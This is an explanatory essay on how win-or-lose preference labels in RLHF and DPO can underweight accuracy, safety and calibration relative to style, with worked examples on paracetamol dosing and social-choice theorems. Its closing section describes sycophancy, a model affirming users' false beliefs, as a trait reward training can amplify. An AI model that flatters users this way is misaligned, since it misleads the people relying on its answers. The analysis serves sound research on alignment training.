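# Which qualities preference labels underweight in language model training

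## How does a preference between two answers become a training signal?

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent and well informed, but doesn't settle how long its answers to people should be, what tone they should take, or how cautious they should be. Developers deal with that in a second stage, post-training, and one of their main tools is preference data, a collection of judgements that one answer to a request is better than another. Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use these judgements because nobody can write down what people want from an answer as a formula for a computer to optimise. It also helps that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

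An answer can be better than the alternative on some quality dimensions, such as factual accuracy, safety, concision or tone, and worse on others. A single judgement covers all of these dimensions at once, so a developer who trains on many judgements is training on a mixture of them, in proportions that perhaps nobody chose.

### What the label stores

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. Answer A is one sentence that correctly gives the limit as 4 grams in 24 hours, or eight 500 mg tablets. Answer B opens warmly, sets out a neat timetable of doses and adds a tip about drinking water, but it gives the limit as 6 grams, which is dangerous. A rater with a few minutes for each pair reads both and picks B.

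With a binary preference label, the dataset holds the question, the two answers, and one bit recording that the rater preferred B. It doesn't record why, or how much better B seemed. If the rater had spotted the wrong dose in B and picked A, the record would look exactly like that of a rater who picked A because it was short. Some products collect even less, only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

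A graded label also records roughly how much better one answer is than the other. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course, which accompanies the book, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Both scales are ordinal. "Much better" outranks "slightly better", but the distance between grades has no fixed meaning, so "slightly better" labels can't be added up to equal one "much better". According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the grade.

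A cardinal score is a number that can be compared and added across questions. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) obtained such scores by asking raters how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse answer with the better one. A rater who caught the dose might pay ten dollars to replace B with A, but only twenty cents to tidy a clumsy sentence in another conversation. On this scale, a gap of 5 is worth five gaps of 1. Marks out of five are not cardinal in this sense, because an answer marked 5 need not be five times as good as an answer marked 1. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that order alone cannot always identify the best model, which the next section discusses.

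### From labels to a score

To train on wins and losses, a developer has to turn them into numbers. The usual way is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ in the formulas below, applied to the difference in scores. When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%.

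Nobody can observe the scores, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It is typically a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced, so that it takes in a question and an answer and puts out one number. Training adjusts the network until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means lowering the average of this quantity over all pairs:

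loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the dose example, the chosen answer is B, which gives the wrong dose. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scores B higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores A higher by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore raises the score of the wrong dose and lowers the score of the right one. One mistaken label does little harm in a large dataset, but if many raters err in the same direction, the reward model will learn their error like any other pattern.

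The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the paracetamol question would not change any predicted choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a well-known gap in what such models determine. Comparisons between answers to the same question do not by themselves put the scores of answers to different questions on a common scale.

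The best-known early use of this method on a general assistant was InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time. They split each ranking into all its pairs, from 6 to 36, and trained the reward model on these pairs with the loss above. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any such dataset contains a good deal of disagreement.

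### From the score to the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole sequence that Ouyang and colleagues followed. They fine-tuned a language model on answers written by people, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then let the language model answer fresh prompts while an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The model as it stands before this last step is the base policy ("policy" being the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, here the words). Training does not maximise the bare score. It maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

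r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π(answer) and π₀(answer) are the probabilities that the model in training and the base policy give to the answer, and β sets how strongly departures from the base policy are penalized. Averaged over answers, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model learned from answers like those of the base policy, so its scores become unreliable on very different text. Without the penalty, the language model may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

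The policy that best balances score against penalty has an exact formula, which multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the base policy gives the correct answer, A, 60% of the time, and the reward model scores B higher by 1. The trained model would then give B 64% of the time with β at 1, and 83% of the time with β at 0.5. A larger β means a stronger penalty, which keeps the trained model closer to the base policy. That helps here only because the base policy was right more often than the raters.

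Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues saw that one can run the exact solution backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy implies a reward, namely β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given question. That term cancels when one subtracts one answer's reward from another's, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. Putting the implied reward into the earlier loss gives:

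loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

The language model now learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers during training. On the dose pair, each update raises the probability of B and lowers that of A, and this effect is strongest while the model's implied scores still rank A above B. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the penalty is still part of the loss, in the comparison with the base policy. DPO in this form uses the same single-bit label as RLHF, so neither method receives information that the label leaves out.

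Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for the reinforcement learning step, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes using 16 answers per prompt. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Because the average serves as the expected score, GRPO doesn't need an extra network to estimate it.

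### The feedback developers use in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running code against tests or comparing a result with a known solution. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted. An LLM judge (a language model used in place of a human assessor) checks an answer against each criterion. Another source is AI preferences, where a language model picks the better answer instead of a human rater. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains these as a response to the difficulty of getting enough human labels.

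Developers mix these sources differently. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) combines three of them when training for helpfulness and safety: a reward model trained only on human preference data, AI judges that mostly follow rubrics, and automatic checks on instructions such as a word limit. Grades are usually discarded, but this reward model learns to predict marks from 1 to 5 for several answers side by side, and the reward is the probability it gives to a 5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes moving further from the classic method by dropping reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to check, the language model itself judges answers using rubrics, after training on a small set of human annotations. Anthropic still pays crowd workers for "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.

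So preference labels remain in use, though they probably make up a smaller share of training than in 2022. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls preferences and rubrics the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks that can't be checked automatically. Outsiders can rarely see how much each source contributes to a given model because, as Lambert complains, the path from a company's stated aims through its data to its model's behaviour is largely unaudited.

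### What "underweighted" means

The intended weight of a quality is how much it should count according to some stated standard. Its revealed weight, estimated from actual choices, is how much a difference in that quality changes the chance that raters prefer an answer. In an invented example, raters choose the accurate answer in 60% of pairs that differ only in accuracy, and the polished answer in 75% of pairs that differ only in polish. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these rates into score differences of 0.41 for accuracy and 1.10 for polish. If the two effects simply add, a polished wrong answer would score 0.69 higher than a plain correct one, and raters would prefer it two times in three.

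A quality is underweighted when its revealed weight, or its effect on the trained model, is smaller than its intended weight implies. The choices alone cannot establish this, because the right weight depends on the task. Favoring polish over accuracy is fine in a birthday poem, but the same weighting in advice about medicines could put someone in hospital. A claim of underweighting therefore needs a standard to compare against, and four are in common use.

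One standard is the developer's own aims. Anthropic directs its post-training at the values in a published constitution, and Microsoft AI has a style guide that rules out, among other things, emojis as a sign-off. Whitfill and Slocum likewise treat the developer's preference as the one to satisfy. Another standard is what users say they care about when asked, which may differ from what they pick when comparing two answers. A third is expert ratings, in this case a pharmacist's. A fourth is the harm avoided, with each error weighed by what happens to a person who acts on it. These standards can conflict on the same data. A pharmacist might give no credit for B's friendly opening, while a worried user might value it a good deal.

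Even a single developer can apply two standards. Ouyang and colleagues told raters labelling training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user when it conflicted with other aims. For the final evaluation, they asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". By the second standard, the training labels gave truthfulness and harmlessness too little weight in cases of conflict, and careful raters would have caused this simply by following their instructions.

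### Where the weight goes missing

A quality can lose weight through the rater's inattention, the label's format, or the training step. In the paracetamol case the cause was inattention, since the rater never checked whether the limit was 4 grams or 6. A more careful rater might have checked, picked A, and felt strongly about it, but a binary label would still have recorded that choice the same way as a mild preference between two synonyms.

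Training can underweight a problem even when a separate signal detects it. Microsoft AI found that 87.8% of the answers that broke its safety policy still scored 3 or more out of 5 from its reward model. A weighted average of that score and a safety judge's verdict could therefore give an unsafe answer a positive reward, so the company gives any unsafe answer the minimum reward regardless of its other scores.

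Each kind of loss needs its own remedy. Hiring pharmacists as raters would help catch the wrong dose, but a binary label still wouldn't record how strongly they objected to it. Asking raters to put a dollar amount on their preference would record that strength, but a rater who believes B is correct will put a large sum on the wrong dose. Neither change helps if training then averages the result away. Testing the finished model cannot by itself show which remedy to try, because all three faults can produce the same polished answer with 6 grams in it.

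## What does a win-or-lose label fail to record?

Even when a rater catches a wrong paracetamol dose, the label looks the same as thousands of correct labels about clumsy sentences and missing headings, so it doesn't record how serious the error is. This matters when improving some answers makes others worse. If training could improve every answer at once, the developer would only need to know which answer in each pair was better.

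Training can improve a model on some prompts while making it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs through a DPO run and found that 27% of them ended with a higher loss than they began with, although the average loss fell. The labels did not record how much a worse result on each prompt would matter to the developer.

### Two models and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the most preferred model from those available, meaning models that are close enough to the base policy and that the network can represent. The only preference involved is the developer's, so the result doesn't depend on raters disagreeing. It also holds no matter how many labels are collected.

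A win-or-lose label doesn't record how much a developer cares about the comparison. Suppose only two models are available, and they differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical prompt, and Model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a cover letter. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical prompt and prefers Model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the cover letter and prefers Model 2. Raters who faithfully apply either developer's preferences will produce the same labels. An algorithm given the same labels and the same two models must make the same choice, so it picks the wrong model for one of the developers. Collecting more labels would not help, because those would also be the same for both developers.

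The paper's main example compares two models on three prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B gives better answers to the other two prompts, with improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two prompts to one, but A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6. If the medical answers differed only in wording, and the gap between them were worth 0.1, the labels would be the same but B would be better overall by 0.3. An algorithm that counts wins gets the first case wrong and the second right, while one that always gives extra weight to medical prompts does the reverse.

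The labels lack a common unit for comparing the gaps between answers' scores across questions. The Bradley–Terry formula also gives the same result if all of a question's scores shift by the same amount, but this is harmless here because, as Whitfill and Slocum prove, such shifts never change which model is best. The developer needs to know whether fixing a medical answer is worth more than fixing a poem, not whether the medical answer is better than the poem.

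The size of a gap can also matter within a single prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Making that choice requires knowing how much better the good result is than the mediocre one, and how much worse the catastrophic one is, not only how the three rank. The same problem arises when a language model samples its answers at random and a way of answering is usually excellent but occasionally dangerous.

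### Can win rates show the size of a gap?

The standard reply is that many labels together do record how far apart two answers are. People make more mistakes when two options are close, so the share of raters who pick the better answer indicates the size of the gap. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 73% win rate implies a score difference of about 1, and a 99% win rate a difference of about 4.6. In economics, *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) presents a theory in which the chance of choosing the worse option falls as the difference in utility grows, and that difference represents the intensity of the preference. Observed choices can then reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another, as well as how they rank them.

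If this is right, Whitfill and Slocum's two developers would not produce the same data after all. In their theorem, each comparison has a fixed outcome. With noisy raters, the medical answer might win 99% of the time for one developer and 55% for the other, so an algorithm could tell the developers apart.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the most favourable case for win-or-lose labels. If people with the same utilities made many noisy choices on every pair, fitting the Bradley–Terry model would recover those utilities up to a constant, and the developer could pick the best answer with no loss. The paper then shows that this breaks down when raters have different utilities and the dataset doesn't record which rater made each choice.

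A win-or-lose label doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Suppose every rater prefers a polished answer to a plain one by 0.4. The polished answer will win about 60% of comparisons. Suppose instead that 70% of raters prefer it by 1.8, while the other 30% have spotted a serious error in it and prefer the plain answer by 10. The polished answer still wins about 60%, but the average gap is 1.74 in favour of the plain one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this can happen whenever the curve linking gaps to win rates is not a straight line. The logistic curve flattens out at the ends, so the strength of the 30%'s objections barely affects the win rate.

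Gölz and colleagues also calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They assume that utilities range from 0 to 1 and that each rater labels one pair. If raters choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, every possible training method has some population for which it achieves only about 40% of the best attainable average utility. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than the best method they study.

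Whitfill and Slocum object to the reply on different grounds, which apply even if all the raters agree. In their view, how often raters choose an answer measures how noticeable a difference is, rather than how much it matters. If two answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the clean one. Nearly everyone who knows the subject will also pick accurate health information over dangerously wrong medical advice. Because the win rates are about the same, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same size.

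In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a 1927 paper about scales for grading handwriting, Thurstone showed that the same true difference in quality can produce different win rates. He imagined two specimens that were equally good on average and both better than a third. Judges agreed closely about the first but disagreed about the second. The first might beat the third in 90 or 95% of judgements, and the second in only 70 or 80%. In chatbot responses, a spelling correction is more like the first specimen, and a factual correction that takes ten minutes to verify is more like the second.

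Experiments in a related field support this. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) studies choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. In its model, a choice is easy when one option is better in every respect, and harder when a person has to weigh an advantage against a disadvantage. Subjects were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their own earlier choice on the problems with the most pronounced trade-offs than on those with the least. How close the options were in value could not fully explain the pattern. In the spelling pair, one answer is better and nothing offsets it, so the comparison is as easy as possible. In the dose pair, a rater has to weigh a wrong number against a warm opening and a neat timetable. The subjects were not comparing chatbot answers, but if the same pattern holds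 for text, the spelling correction could have the *higher* win rate of the two.

In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish between win rates that would all be described as "nearly everyone", since 99% implies a gap of 4.6 and 99.99% implies 9.2. But the number of labels required to measure gaps of very different sizes quickly becomes impractically large. In the three-prompt example, the medical gap is 500 times the size of the others. If the medical answer wins 99% of the time, each of the other gaps corresponds to a win rate of 50.23%. Distinguishing that from a coin toss, at the usual two standard errors, takes almost 190,000 labels on that one pair.

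Real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, and a single outcome can't reveal a frequency. A reward model can still learn frequencies by pooling evidence across pairs. Even if no pair appears twice, the training data will include thousands of answers with and without spelling mistakes, so the model can learn how often that kind of difference decides the outcome. Kaufmann and colleagues note that standard RLHF relies entirely on this sort of generalisation to learn the strength of a preference. But the pooled figure is still a frequency, so the spelling objection applies to it as much as to the figure for a single pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers also often discard frequencies they do have by reducing several raters' judgements to a majority vote before fitting the model, which makes a 51% win look the same as a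 99% win.

Response time may also indicate how strong a preference is, since raters often decide faster when their preference is strong. But it has a similar weakness. Shubatt and Yang found that trade-offs also predict how long people take, so a quick decision may only mean that the choice was easy.

The reply therefore holds only for differences of one kind that raters find equally easy to spot, such as small and large spelling mistakes, where a higher win rate is decent evidence of a larger gap. Win rates are poor evidence for comparing a spelling mistake with a wrong dose, which is the comparison a developer needs to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to style. Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay data also fit the Bradley–Terry assumption badly.

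### Questions as voters

Whitfill and Slocum show that ordinal data can lead to the wrong model, but not how bad that model can be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) quantify the loss in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* by treating training as an election.

Zhao and colleagues picture a base model as a collection of strategies learned from its training text, such as answering directly or working step by step and checking for errors. In their picture, post-training only changes which of these strategies the model uses for which question. Each question is treated as a voter that ranks the strategies, the candidates, by how good an answer each would give. The model can't choose the best strategy for every question because it can't tell all the questions apart in advance. For instance, it may be unable to tell whether checking will help with a particular maths problem. They assume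 unlimited labels with no errors and no disagreement between raters, so that any loss comes from the format of the data.

Their first example uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each place on each ballot. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one, and last place none. Bradley–Terry training imitates this rule. Halpern and colleagues set out the proof for an ideal case, in which the win rate of every pair is known and each answer can have any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average, which is a rescaled Borda count. The predicted average rises with the answer's score, so answers with higher average win rates get higher scores.

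Suppose a model must use one strategy for all of three questions. With illustrative names and numbers, the example looks like this:

| | Direct | Specialist | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The careful strategy is not the best on any question, but it is nearly the best on all of them and has the highest total. The Borda count instead picks the direct strategy, which is slightly better on two questions and useless on the third. If the careful strategy were worth only 0.1 on question 3, its total would fall to 1.9 and the direct strategy would be the right choice, but every ranking would stay the same.

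Zhao and colleagues think preference labels can undervalue backtracking, which means stopping to reconsider a step. Models that reason well often backtrack, but most of the backtracking they examined in the model DeepSeek R1 served no purpose on the problem at hand. For each of 50 problems, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the rater. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct and one is long-winded, but backtracking helps on other problems, where the first attempt would have gone wrong. The experiment used a simulated rater, though, and it measured preferences between answers, not the effect of training on them.

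For any base model and any algorithm that learns only from ordinal data, there is a set of utilities for which the trained model falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This general theorem assumes that questions far outnumber both the strategies and the categories the model can distinguish.

The proof fixes the labels first and chooses the stakes afterwards. Suppose a model has 100 strategies and faces ten equal groups of questions that it can't tell apart. Group 1 ranks strategy 1 first, group 2 ranks strategy 2 first, and so on. However the trained model divides its answers among the strategies, it must use at least one of these ten no more than 10% of the time. Suppose that is strategy 7. On the questions in group 7, let strategy 7 be worth almost 1 and every other strategy almost nothing. On all other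 questions, let every strategy be worth about 0.01. Tiny differences in value preserve the original rankings, so these stakes are consistent with every label. The trained model then averages at most about 0.019 per question, while a model that always used strategy 7 would average 0.109, nearly six times as much.

Noise in people's choices doesn't always make it possible to learn the best policy. Developers normally assume a logistic form, in which the win rate depends on the difference between two utilities, and Zhao and colleagues accept earlier work's finding that this is enough to learn the best policy. But they prove that the impossibility result holds again if the win rate is u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is the utility of an answer. This win rate depends only on the ratio of the utilities, so an answer worth 1 beats an answer worth 0.5 two times in three, and so does an answer worth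 0.02 against one worth 0.01. The possible loss under this rule grows in direct proportion to the number of strategies, which is faster than in the noiseless theorem. It grows faster because the noisy result allows some questions to have much more at stake than others, whereas the noiseless square-root result holds even when the utilities for every question add up to 1, and not because noise makes things worse.

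Developers can therefore infer the strength of a preference from win rates only if they know the rule that connects strength to noise, and more than one rule can often explain the single win rate observed for each pair. Zhao and colleagues think such rules mostly can't be verified in practice. They suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. This would keep trivial differences out of the data, but it suits only tasks where a coarse measure of success is enough. They also cite a result from voting theory that a small number of cardinal scores, growing with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, is enough to keep the worst-case loss below a fixed factor.

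### Rare and large against frequent and small

These worst-case theorems prove that damaging situations exist, but not that they are common. A developer whose prompts all had similar stakes might lose very little by counting wins. The proofs also don't show which qualities, such as safety, accuracy or style, would be underweighted.

An ordinal method can wrongly reject a compromise that does well everywhere, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, or wrongly promote one that nobody much wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second error. One third of users love long summaries, one third love short ones, and one third slightly prefer a medium length. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, against 1 for the medium one, but DPO ranks the medium one highest. Halpern and colleagues report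 a similar complaint about the Borda count, a classic one, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

In each of these examples, taking strength of preference into account would have changed the outcome. Suppose one quality improves an answer by a large amount G on a share p of prompts, another improves it by a small amount g on a share q, and the model can't have both. Counting wins favours the second quality whenever q is greater than p. Adding up the value favours the first whenever p × G is greater than q × g. When both conditions hold, we can predict that the frequent, small improvement will win even though the rare, large one is worth more.

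Suppose that correcting dangerous doses is worth 100 units on 1% of prompts, and better formatting is worth 0.2 units on 30%. Averaged over all prompts, the corrections are worth 1 unit and the formatting 0.06, yet labels that reward formatting outnumber those that reward corrections by thirty to one. The Bradley–Terry loss does not correct this imbalance, because when two answers have equal scores, every label pushes the scores apart equally hard, whether the answers differ in a dose or a heading.

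The prediction depends on three conditions. The two qualities have to compete, as they do when a model has limited room to change or can't tell which prompts need which treatment. The standard for the intended weight has to count the size of an improvement, which a standard based on harm does but one based on the share of satisfied users may not. Win rates also have to be a poor guide to the size of an improvement. If raters also fail to notice the wrong dose, the corrections will do even worse than the prediction implies, but part of the shortfall will then come from the raters' inattention rather than from the label.

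It seems likely that severe factual errors and safety failures are often rare but make a large difference when they occur, while style differs in almost every pair. Accuracy and safety are therefore natural candidates for underweighting, but this is a guess about the data and doesn't follow from the theorems. In a field where most answers contain a serious error, accuracy would decide most of the labels and the argument would not apply.

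A developer can also compensate by changing the mix of data, for example by collecting many more pairs about medicines to give medical accuracy more weight. But someone has to decide how many more, which requires judging how much medical errors matter. The mix can also have unexpected effects. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of one mediocre answer among the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

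### Qualities that no single pair contains

A win-or-lose label compares two answers to one question, so it can't record qualities such as calibration, which show only across many answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A rater who sees "I'm certain it's Canberra" next to "It's probably Canberra" can check the capital of Australia, but not how often the model is right when it sounds certain.

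A win-or-lose label doesn't record how much better one answer is than another, so adding up labels can favour worse-calibrated answers even when raters know all the facts. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets nine right. It could say each time that it is 90% sure, or that it is certain. A rater would reasonably prefer the certain version of the nine correct answers and the hedged version of the wrong one, so the certain version wins nine to one. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, adds up the squared distances between stated confidence and outcome, and lower totals are better. The certain version scores 1.00 and the hedged version 0.90, because hedging gains more on the wrong answer than it loses on the nine correct ones. A cardinal score for each answer could reward calibration here, provided the rater knows the truth and the score penalises confident errors heavily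 enough.

Variety is harder to recover. If a thousand people ask for a short poem about autumn and the model gives them all the same good one, that poem may win every comparison it enters. No rater sees the other 999 copies, so the labels don't record the repetition. Putting a price on each comparison would not reveal it either. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a model's value is the sum of its answers' scores, each multiplied by the probability of giving that answer. Under this assumption, a model that always returns the highest-scoring poem can never be worse than one that varies.

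## How does training raise one quality and not another?

A quality can improve less than others because few of the labels used to fit the scores favor answers that have it. It can also improve less because the language model's shift towards high-scoring answers during training depends on which answers the base policy already tends to give.

### How hard each pair pushes

For a single pair, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the margin d, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Each training step widens the margin in proportion to how steeply the loss falls:

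push = 1 − σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^d)

The push from a pair is also the probability that the model currently gives to the rater having picked the other answer. When the model scores the two answers equally, the push is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the model scores the rater's choice higher by 2, and to about 0.018 when the margin is 4. If the model scores the rater's choice lower by 2, the push is 0.88. The push is therefore largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, regardless of how important those pairs are.

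In the earlier example, formatting labels outnumbered dose labels by thirty to one. Each label pushes with a force of 0.5 in the first update, so thirty formatting labels push towards better formatting with a total force of 15, compared with 0.5 from the single dose label.

The fading helps rare qualities a little, because once the model has fitted the formatting pairs, any dose pairs it still gets wrong have relatively more influence. But this works well only if raters are consistent. If polished answers win 75% of similar pairs, the margin settles at 1.10, where the wins and the losses push equally hard in total, in opposite directions. Each lost comparison still pushes with a force of 0.75 at that point, so inconsistent labels about style keep pushing on the model throughout training.

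A loss that used the size of each gap would change the balance. Whitfill and Slocum propose fitting the margin to w, the amount a rater would pay for the better answer:

loss = (d − w)²

The push is now 2 × (w − d). At the start, it is 200 for a dose correction worth 100 and 0.4 for a formatting improvement worth 0.2, a ratio of 500 to 1. Thirty formatting labels have a combined push of 12, against 200 for the one dose label. The squared loss also stops widening the margin at w and pulls it back if it goes past, whereas the logistic loss keeps widening the margin of a pair that raters always judge the same way. The drawback is that if a rater wrongly puts 100 on the 6 gram answer, that label pushes just as hard in the wrong direction.

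### Pairs that end up worse

The same arithmetic helps interpret the DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum traced, in which 27 of 100 validation prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. DPO begins with the model identical to the base policy, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69. A higher loss at the end means the model has moved towards the rejected answer relative to the chosen one, so the trained model's implied scores agreed with the label on about 73% of the pairs.

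Whitfill and Slocum see this as evidence that training makes arbitrary trade-offs between prompts. That may be right, but disagreement between raters would produce a similar figure. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the raters Whitfill and Slocum hired for their own dataset agreed about 67%. If raters depart from the majority equally often on every pair, then between one label in six and one in five goes against the majority view. A model that had learned the majority's preferences perfectly would still end with a higher loss on the pairs with those labels, even if training had made no trade-offs between prompts.

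With only 100 prompts, the 27% also has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so noisy labels could account for most of it. The trace shows that a falling average can hide pairs that get steadily worse, but not that the model's answers got worse on those prompts or that training favored style over accuracy. To find that out, someone would have to give the 27 pairs to several more raters, then check which qualities separated the answers in the pairs where the raters agreed with the original label.

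### Which features grow

Once the reward is fixed, the change in the model's behaviour depends on the answers that the base policy already gives. The best policy reweights those answers by e^(r/β), which is close to 1 + r/β when the penalty β is large. Let g be any feature of an answer, such as its word count, or a variable that equals 1 if the answer contains a table and 0 if it doesn't. Writing E for an average over the base policy's answers to a prompt, the new average of g is approximately:

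E[g × (1 + r/β)] / E[1 + r/β] ≈ E[g] + (E[g × r] − E[g] × E[r]) / β

The last bracket is the covariance of g and r, which is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. So, to a first approximation:

change in g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share p of the base policy's answers, the covariance simplifies to:

p × (1 − p) × (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it)

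The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers have the feature, and shrinks towards zero when nearly all or nearly none do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact version of the rule for any β, with e^(r/β) in place of r. They also show that the rule holds throughout training if it is applied to the current policy's answers instead of the base policy's. A feature therefore spreads more slowly as the share of answers that have it approaches 100%.

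Suppose the reward model gives 3 points for accuracy and 1 point for good formatting. The base policy is already accurate in 98% of its answers but formats only half of them well, and the two features occur independently.

| | Accuracy | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for having it | 3 | 1 |
| Share of answers before training | 98% | 50% |
| p(1 − p) | 0.0196 | 0.25 |
| Covariance with the reward | 0.059 | 0.25 |
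| Share after training with β at 10 | 98.5% | 52.5% |
| Share after training with β at 1 | 99.9% | 73.1% |

Formatting has a third of the weight of accuracy but grows much faster, because accuracy has little room left to grow. The reward has not neglected accuracy, although comparing the model before and after training could suggest that. With β at 1, training removes 95% of the inaccurate answers and only 46% of the badly formatted ones. A better comparison uses the odds, the share of answers with a feature divided by the share without it. Training multiplies the odds of accuracy by 20 and those of good formatting by 2.7. The logarithms of these factors are 3 and 1, the original weights.

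A feature can also grow slowly because it is rare, in which case there may be a real shortfall. Suppose the base policy asks about liver disease before giving a paracetamol dose in only 2% of answers, and asking earns 3 points. The factor p(1 − p) is again 0.0196. With β at 10, training raises the share only to 2.7%, and even with β at 1, only to 29%. If GRPO samples 16 answers per group, 72% of the groups will contain no answer that asks the question, so training can't reinforce asking in those groups.

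The simple rule for recovering the weights fails when qualities occur together. Suppose that the base policy's accurate answers tend to be plain and its inaccurate ones polished, and that the reward model gives 1 point for accuracy and 2 for polish:

| Type of answer | Share before training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and plain | 40% | 1 |
| Accurate and polished | 10% | 3 |
| Inaccurate and plain | 10% | 0 |
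| Inaccurate and polished | 40% | 2 |

The accurate answers have a mean reward of 1.4 and the inaccurate ones 1.6, so light training makes the model less accurate even though accuracy itself raises the reward. With β at 10, the share of accurate answers falls from 50% to 49.5%. With β at 1, it recovers to 50.3%, because answers with both qualities have the highest reward and make up a growing share of the output. The share of polished answers at that setting rises from 50% to 81%. If the two qualities were independent, the same reward would raise accuracy to 73%.

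These formulas describe an ideal result, in which training can adjust the probability of every answer separately. Real networks share parameters across prompts, and training runs often stop early. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

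### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance rule to it by setting g to 1 when an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 when it doesn't. Under gentle training, sycophancy on a prompt increases exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than the correcting ones. They call this difference the mean reward gap. Even when the gap is positive, there is very little agreement to amplify if the base policy almost always corrects the user.

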